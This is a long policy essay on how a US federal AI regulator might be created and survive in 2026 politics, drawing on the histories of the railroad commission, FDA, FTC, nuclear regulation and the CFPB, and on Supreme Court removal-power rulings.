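The Trump administration is regulating frontier models without any of these bills. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR, which would require approval before a release, would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

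A White House task force on super intelligence, often called the SI Force, now handles much of this work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, while Congress has yet to pass the mandatory audits that Trahan and Obernolte proposed in June. Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked Clayton for a comprehensive plan on AI safety and cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

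The arrangement is fast, but it depends on one president's interest in the subject. It also affects Commerce's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which all three bills would build on. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Safety advocates may welcome a White House that can block a model in a day, but it could as easily approve one for reasons unrelated to safety.

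### Democrats after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They are nearly united on preemption, and the bill to repeal Trump's order brought together Beyer, Jacobs, and Ted Lieu of California, the vice chair of the House Democratic caucus. They are much less united about what federal regulation to create. In June, Lieu rejected the Great American AI Act, which a Democrat had co-written, because he said it left out too many issues. He promised that a House Democratic commission would produce its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that, on the same Wednesday in October, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers and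 Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

Democrats have proposed at least five plans, not counting the data center moratorium from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the plans differ on how to regulate. Schiff wants approval before release, while Trahan wants audits without binding federal standards. Others differ on which harm to address first, which divides the party in the same way as the coalition. Liability helps people whom AI has already injured, licensing addresses disasters that haven't happened, and the moratorium helps people who live near data centers.

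Committees will probably matter more than sponsors. Trahan sits on House Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation. Cantwell, who helped strike the state-law ban in 2025, is the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce and in line to lead it. Schiff's bill may have to go through her committee, and she already has her own framework. The House moved slowly even when the sponsors agreed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

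The 2028 presidential election gives members of Congress reasons both to pass AI safeguards and to hold off. In a series that Transformer published in December, Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters were asking for, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, urged his own party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. A poll in the same series found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Some Democrats may decide they would gain more by campaigning on the issue than by compromising with Trump, whose veto Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. That would take 67 senators if all of them voted, and only one of the three bills has any Republican sponsors, with just one.

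## What the regulators that lasted had in common

If Congress passes one of the AI bills, its sponsors will have to preserve the new agency's powers after many of the people who voted for it have left Congress, as the sponsors of the older laws had to. The table compares those older cases with the AI alliance. Blank cells mark things that have not happened yet.

| | Railroads, 1887 | Food and drugs, 1906 | Antitrust, 1914 | Nuclear power, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
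|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Farm districts, oil producers, merchants | Women's clubs, doctors, state chemists, some producers | Farm-state Democrats, unions, some business groups | Scientists, environmentalists, neighbors of plants, and officials who wanted more energy | Safety advocates, unions, opponents of data centers, child-safety groups |
| Shared demand | Fairer freight rates | A national law against adulterated and mislabeled goods | A clearer law on monopoly | A regulator that did not also promote the industry | No federal ban on state AI laws |
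| What each partner received | Farm districts: a pooling ban and a short-haul rule. Oil producers: a rebate ban. Merchants: a commission | Clubs and doctors: more honest labels, little on false cures. Straight whiskey distillers: an advantage that ended in 1909 | Farm-state Democrats: a list of banned practices. Unions: clauses that judges soon gutted. Business: a commission | Scientists: a separate regulator with its own research office. Neighbors: more information. Officials: an energy research agency | Safety advocates: mild state laws. Some unions: contract terms. Some neighbors: canceled projects |
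| Form of the agency | Five-member commission | Bureau in the Agriculture Department | Five-member commission | Five-member commission | |
| Ten years later | No power to set rates | Active on food, weak on medicines | Courts had narrowed its main power | All its powers, and stricter rules after Three Mile Island | |
| In 2026 | Closed in 1995; a small board does the remaining work | The FDA, which decides whether a new drug can go on sale | Still exists; the president can fire its members at will | Still exists; rewriting its rules on the president's orders | No federal regulator |

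### The second law

All four agencies survived their first ten years, but only the nuclear commission still had all the powers Congress had given it. The Supreme Court cut back the railroad law ten years after it passed, the food law after five, and the trade commission's main power after six.

The railroad, drug and trade regulators recovered because Congress passed another law. That took nineteen years for the railroad commission, twenty-two for the trade commission and thirty-two for the food and drug officials. The nuclear commission started with strong powers because Congress had already given them to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the 1974 Act replaced to fix its problems.

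The coalition behind the second law was seldom the original one. Merchants and Theodore Roosevelt led the campaign for the 1906 railroad law, and small shopkeepers led the one for the 1936 price discrimination law. Only the women's organizations campaigned for both the first law and the second, the food and drug acts of 1906 and 1938. Between laws, railroad commissioners and FDA officials did much to keep the issues under discussion. An agency isn't always necessary, since the unions had no office defending their clauses in the Clayton Act and still got a better law in 1932.

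The stronger regulators' procedures also made companies act first. After 1906 railroads, rather than the commission, had to go to court, and drug companies and utilities need approval in advance. The trade commission has mostly had to bring a case after the damage was done, and it was the least effective of the four in its early decades.

### How often agencies disappear

These four agencies are famous partly because they survived. Herbert Kaufman tried to study agencies more systematically in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), comparing those that existed in 1923 with those in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports that Kaufman found 27 closures among 421 agencies, about 6 percent.

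Lewis got a very different result. He used the government's official manual, which lists closed agencies, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

The difference arises mainly because Kaufman compared lists of agencies from only two years, 1923 and 1973. Suppose Congress had created 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960. Comparing the two lists would show 40 new agencies and no closures, because the other 60 would be on neither list. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

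Lewis and Kaufman also asked somewhat different questions. Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some staff continued some of the work. He agrees with Kaufman that the government rarely gives up the work itself, as with the board that replaced the railroad commission.

Lewis's data include 251 closures in about 6,500 years of agency life, a risk of a little under 4 percent a year. The risk rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation. If the yearly risk goes from 4 to 6.7 percent and stays there, the chance of lasting ten years falls from about two in three to one in two. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled the House and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by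 statute were about half as likely to close as those that presidents or departments set up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to test an old idea that an agency is in most danger when it is new and gets safer as it gains supporters. They found that the risk of being closed was low in the first year, peaked around the fifth and then declined. Their explanation is that closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait to see how it does, and learn mostly from rare bad news such as a scandal or an accident. Agencies were also safer when the federal deficit was large, probably because severance pay and moving the work elsewhere cost money at first. The data could not rule out an alternative explanation, that agencies become more expensive to run as they age.

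These figures cover only the first of the three tests, existence.

### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied the less visible kinds of failure by following reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and several other subjects after Congress passed them. He argues that the lasting reforms destroyed the old arrangement and changed who had a stake in the subject. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also provided for closing the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines reorganized to compete, and several that couldn't went bankrupt or merged, leaving little of the old system to go back to.

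The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress free to open new ones in the usual way. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, as *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book, notes. Patashnik also describes "smothering", in which a reform stays on the books while new policies defeat its purpose (Kelman 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). In the 1920s, judges did much the same to the Clayton Act's labor clauses.

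This helps explain why trucking companies loyally defended the railroad commission after building their businesses around its permits. A regulation can therefore last because it has changed an industry, yet still serve that industry better than the public.

The size of the original majority matters too. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite a study which found that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if more members voted against it. They think narrow party-line laws are especially fragile, because the losing party has a reason to keep fighting. The older regulators all began with broad support in Congress, but a law can pass with a large majority and still be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare's coverage, paid for partly by charges of up to $800 on richer retirees. Opponents falsely told all retirees that they would owe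 the full amount, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

### Two theories of agency design

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in the late 1980s that American agencies are often weak because their opponents help design them. Supporters rarely have enough votes to pass a law alone, so they have to bargain with opponents, who ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy appeals to judges. Supporters add restrictions of their own, because they expect to lose power someday and don't want the other side to take over a flexible agency. The resulting agency can be poorly designed for its job.

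There are many examples, including the Senate's limit on FDA seizures in 1935 and the apple growers' clause that nearly became law in 1938. After the 2008 financial crisis, Representative Barney Frank wanted to merge two agencies that oversaw financial markets, but the farm lobby's allies in Congress kept them separate. The 1974 Act fits less well, since its critics strengthened a bill that the utilities had already endorsed. The 1887 compromise also fits less well, since the commission, which farm-state members had resisted, proved more useful than their short-haul rule.

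Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, writing in the same period, were more optimistic about what a winning coalition could do. Legislators can't watch an agency every day, but they can set its procedures, including who may complain and who has to prove what. If the procedures favor the groups that won in Congress, the agency will tend to keep deciding in their favor without further help. This is usually called stacking the deck. The 1910 rule requiring railroads to justify rate increases worked this way in 1911, when the commission refused one.

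Patashnik and Zelizer object that the losers usually also get to shape some of an agency's procedures in their favor, and that the groups themselves change. Farm groups had turned against the railroad commission's newest powers by 1924, so a procedure designed to please farmers in 1920 would soon have stopped pleasing them. Lewis objects that both theories assume an agency's structure will last, but more than half of the agencies he studied had closed. He suggests that detailed statutes, required procedures and special funding may be more durable than an agency's independence from politicians.

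The older cases support him on procedures. The rule that a company must prove a drug is safe before selling it has lasted since 1938 under presidents of both parties, and it protects the public even when officials are cautious or new. The evidence on special funding is much newer and less encouraging.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) through the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to protect people from deceptive loans and other financial products. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed the bureau, and consumer groups and unions campaigned for it. The act passed largely on party lines.

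The designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) expected attacks from banks and their allies in Congress, so they funded it without the yearly vote in Congress that most agencies need. The bureau's director requests money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which pays it from its own earnings up to a limit. That limit was originally 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for inflation. The law also gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could fire only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

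In 2025 the second Trump administration tried to shrink the CFPB from the inside by cutting up to 90 percent of its staff, and a judge blocked the cuts that March, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). In August an appeals panel ruled that the judge had gone too far. Russell Vought, the acting director, said in October that he expected to close the agency within months, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court* reported.

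Vought's administration also found a weakness in the CFPB's funding, which Dodd-Frank lets the bureau draw from the Fed's "combined earnings". Government lawyers argued that "earnings" meant profits, and that the Fed, which was losing money, had none to give. Vought therefore would not ask for more. On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant revenue. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* says she found the lawyers' reading inconsistent with how everyone involved had always understood the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that her reading distorts the statute and raises a constitutional problem, since the Constitution gives Congress control over spending.

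Vought then asked for $145 million to keep the bureau going through March 2026. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that three federal judges had rejected the administration's theory by the end of September. The administration has since suspended its refusal to ask for money, a policy that "almost shuttered" the agency, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

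The administration kept trying to cut the staff, and in March 2026 it asked for permission to go from 1,174 people to 556. In June the full appeals court refused to allow the cuts immediately but sent the revised plan back to the trial judge (Orrick, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay*, 2026). In July the CFPB and its employees' union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and the judge approved the deal (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

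Congress also cut the CFPB's funding limit directly in July 2025, from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, according to the car dealers' association NIADA. The bureau's legal protection against annual budget fights did not stop a new majority from making this cut with one vote.

The CFPB still exists and has most of its legal powers, but it is doing badly when judged by how much it uses them. Bloomberg Government described it early in 2026 as having restarted bank examinations "at least cosmetically". Its funding design assumed that the director would want the money, so it protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but offered little protection against a hostile president who could pick the director. The bureau's most effective defender was a union of its employees, who could show a court that they were about to lose their jobs.

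The CFPB's history also fits Lewis's findings closely. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress when it began, and Republicans held all three in 2025. The agency had gained few Republican supporters in its first fifteen years. An AI law passed on a party-line vote would have the same problem when the other party took power.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the commission of 1887

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, *Trump v. Slaughter*, removed another form of protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, argued that the Constitution grants executive power to a single president. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to fire them. The Court said that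 an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, which includes issuing rules, judging cases and suing companies. Any important regulator does at least one of these.

Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". So Congress could probably still create an independent body to study AI and report to it. It created a similar body for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and closed it in 1995 after Republicans took control of Congress.

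The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. In a case about Fed governor Lisa Cook, it upheld the governors' protection from removal, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that deal with monetary policy should escape the rule, and pointed out that the decision upset a practice dating back to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

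The 1887 Act protected its commissioners in the same words that Congress later used for the trade commission. After *Slaughter*, Congress can still create a commission of that kind, but a president can probably fire any member for disagreeing. The Court did not rule on every commission, so the status of the others depends on future cases.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate approval of an agency's members, set a minimum number of members for a decision, or require more than a simple majority. These rules make it harder for an agency to act. They would help a coalition that feared an overactive regulator, but the AI alliance mostly fears an idle one, and a president who wanted it idle could fire so many members that too few remained to make decisions.

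The older cases suggest that job protection mattered less than its defenders think. The FDA has never been an independent commission, yet it became the strongest regulator of the four. The trade commission became more lenient in the 1920s through ordinary appointments, and the Supreme Court's 1935 ruling upholding job protection was in favor of William Humphrey, who had thought the commission too hard on business. The railroad commission's job protection didn't stop the courts from taking away its powers. Job protection probably mattered more before a law passed, because it reassured partners who distrusted each other, so losing it weakens Foster and Warren's explanation of how such partners reach a bargain.

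### Kolko, Skowronek and Sanders across the cases

| Case | Kolko: the industry wanted it | Skowronek: courts and parties shaped it | Sanders: farm regions pushed it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad Act of 1887 | Mostly wrong about who demanded it, better on who gained | Right about the judges who weakened it | Mostly right |
| Railroad laws, 1903 to 1920 | Right about 1903, doubtful after that | Mostly right | Partly right, since merchants and Republicans were essential |
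| Antitrust laws of 1914 | Partly right about the commission | Right about the judges | Right about the Clayton Act |
| Food and drugs, 1906 to 1938 | Weak, because the favored firms lost control | Partly right; a department's bureau did most of the work | Weak |
| Nuclear power in the 1970s | Weak on the split, though industry accepted it | Partly right, but judges made the agency do more | No farm coalition to test |

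Sanders gives the best account of where the votes came from in 1887 and 1914. Her explanation depends on a large group of neighboring districts with similar economies, so it is much less useful for food regulation, where farmers in one region fought farmers in another over lard. It also fits AI poorly, because data center opponents live in both Republican and Democratic areas, and neither the unions nor the safety advocates control a region.

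Kolko is usually wrong about how regulators began, because companies that accept a law, or want one clause in it, have not necessarily asked for the law. He is more useful on what happens later, when the original coalition has dispersed but the companies still deal with the regulator every day. Within a year of the law that created it, the trade commission gave businesses the advance rulings that Congress had refused to authorize. Truckers had no part in creating the railroad commission but became its main beneficiaries fifty years later, which Kolko's theory of origins would not have predicted.

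Overall, Skowronek's theory best explains whether a regulator lasts. He expects old institutions to resist new ones, and the courts cut back the railroad, food, antitrust and labor laws in turn. The Supreme Court is still cutting back such laws in 2026, though it is now transferring power to the president rather than to judges. Skowronek's theory explains less about how regulators recovered, which depended on particular people noticing an opportunity. Carpenter's argument about reputation better explains the FDA's recovery, but the railroad commission recovered in 1906 with a poor reputation, after a decade of losing in court.

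### How AI differs from the older cases

AI changes much faster than railroads or medicines did. The Troy freight case took more than five years and the railroad merger plan nine. Dodd-Frank was also slow. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. The 18-month delay in most of the SAFE AI draft would be short by those standards, but the models the draft was written for would be old by then. This is another argument for making companies prove that a product is safe. The 1938 drug law worked on thalidomide, which did not exist when Congress wrote the law, whereas a rule about one type of model could become useless as soon as developers changed the design.

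A regulator overseeing only about five frontier developers would not need the thousands of staff that a national railroad system required. But the small number also makes the industry's influence harder to resist, because each company has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying and experts who leave the regulator have few other employers. The older coalitions also got considerable help from businesses that were losing to the companies the coalitions wanted regulated, such as independent oil producers and makers of real jam. Smaller AI developers are less likely to help, because many worry that rules for the largest companies will eventually apply to them.

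National security matters for AI in a way it didn't for railroads or food. Nuclear power is the nearest comparison, and its critics gained most from hearings that put experts' doubts on the public record. An AI regulator would probably have to keep much of its best evidence secret, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon, so outside critics would have less evidence to use. Security also gives presidents a reason to act without waiting for Congress, as the government did when it took two leading models offline in June 2026. But the military and intelligence agencies want the best models for themselves, so the government could end up both promoting and policing the industry, as it did with nuclear power before 1974.

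Farmers paid the railroads' rates every season, and the FDA could count the people who died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, but the harms that most worry AI safety advocates have mostly not happened. Local opponents and child-safety groups care about AI harms that are already visible, including fake sexual images and higher electricity bills. It is harder to get a law against a disaster that has only been forecast. The nuclear scientists did it in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, but officials who wanted more energy had their own reasons to pass that bill, and people already knew what an atomic bomb could do.

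If Carpenter and Lewis are right that politicians learn about agencies mainly from bad news, an AI regulator that prevented a disaster would also have little to show for it. By its fifth year, it might look like an expensive response to a problem that didn't exist. The railroad and drug regulators got their strongest powers only after a failure had shown Congress what was missing. Congress could learn the same way from most AI harms, such as a fraud or a cyberattack, but not from the kind of accident that safety advocates fear most, because it might leave nobody alive to pass another law.
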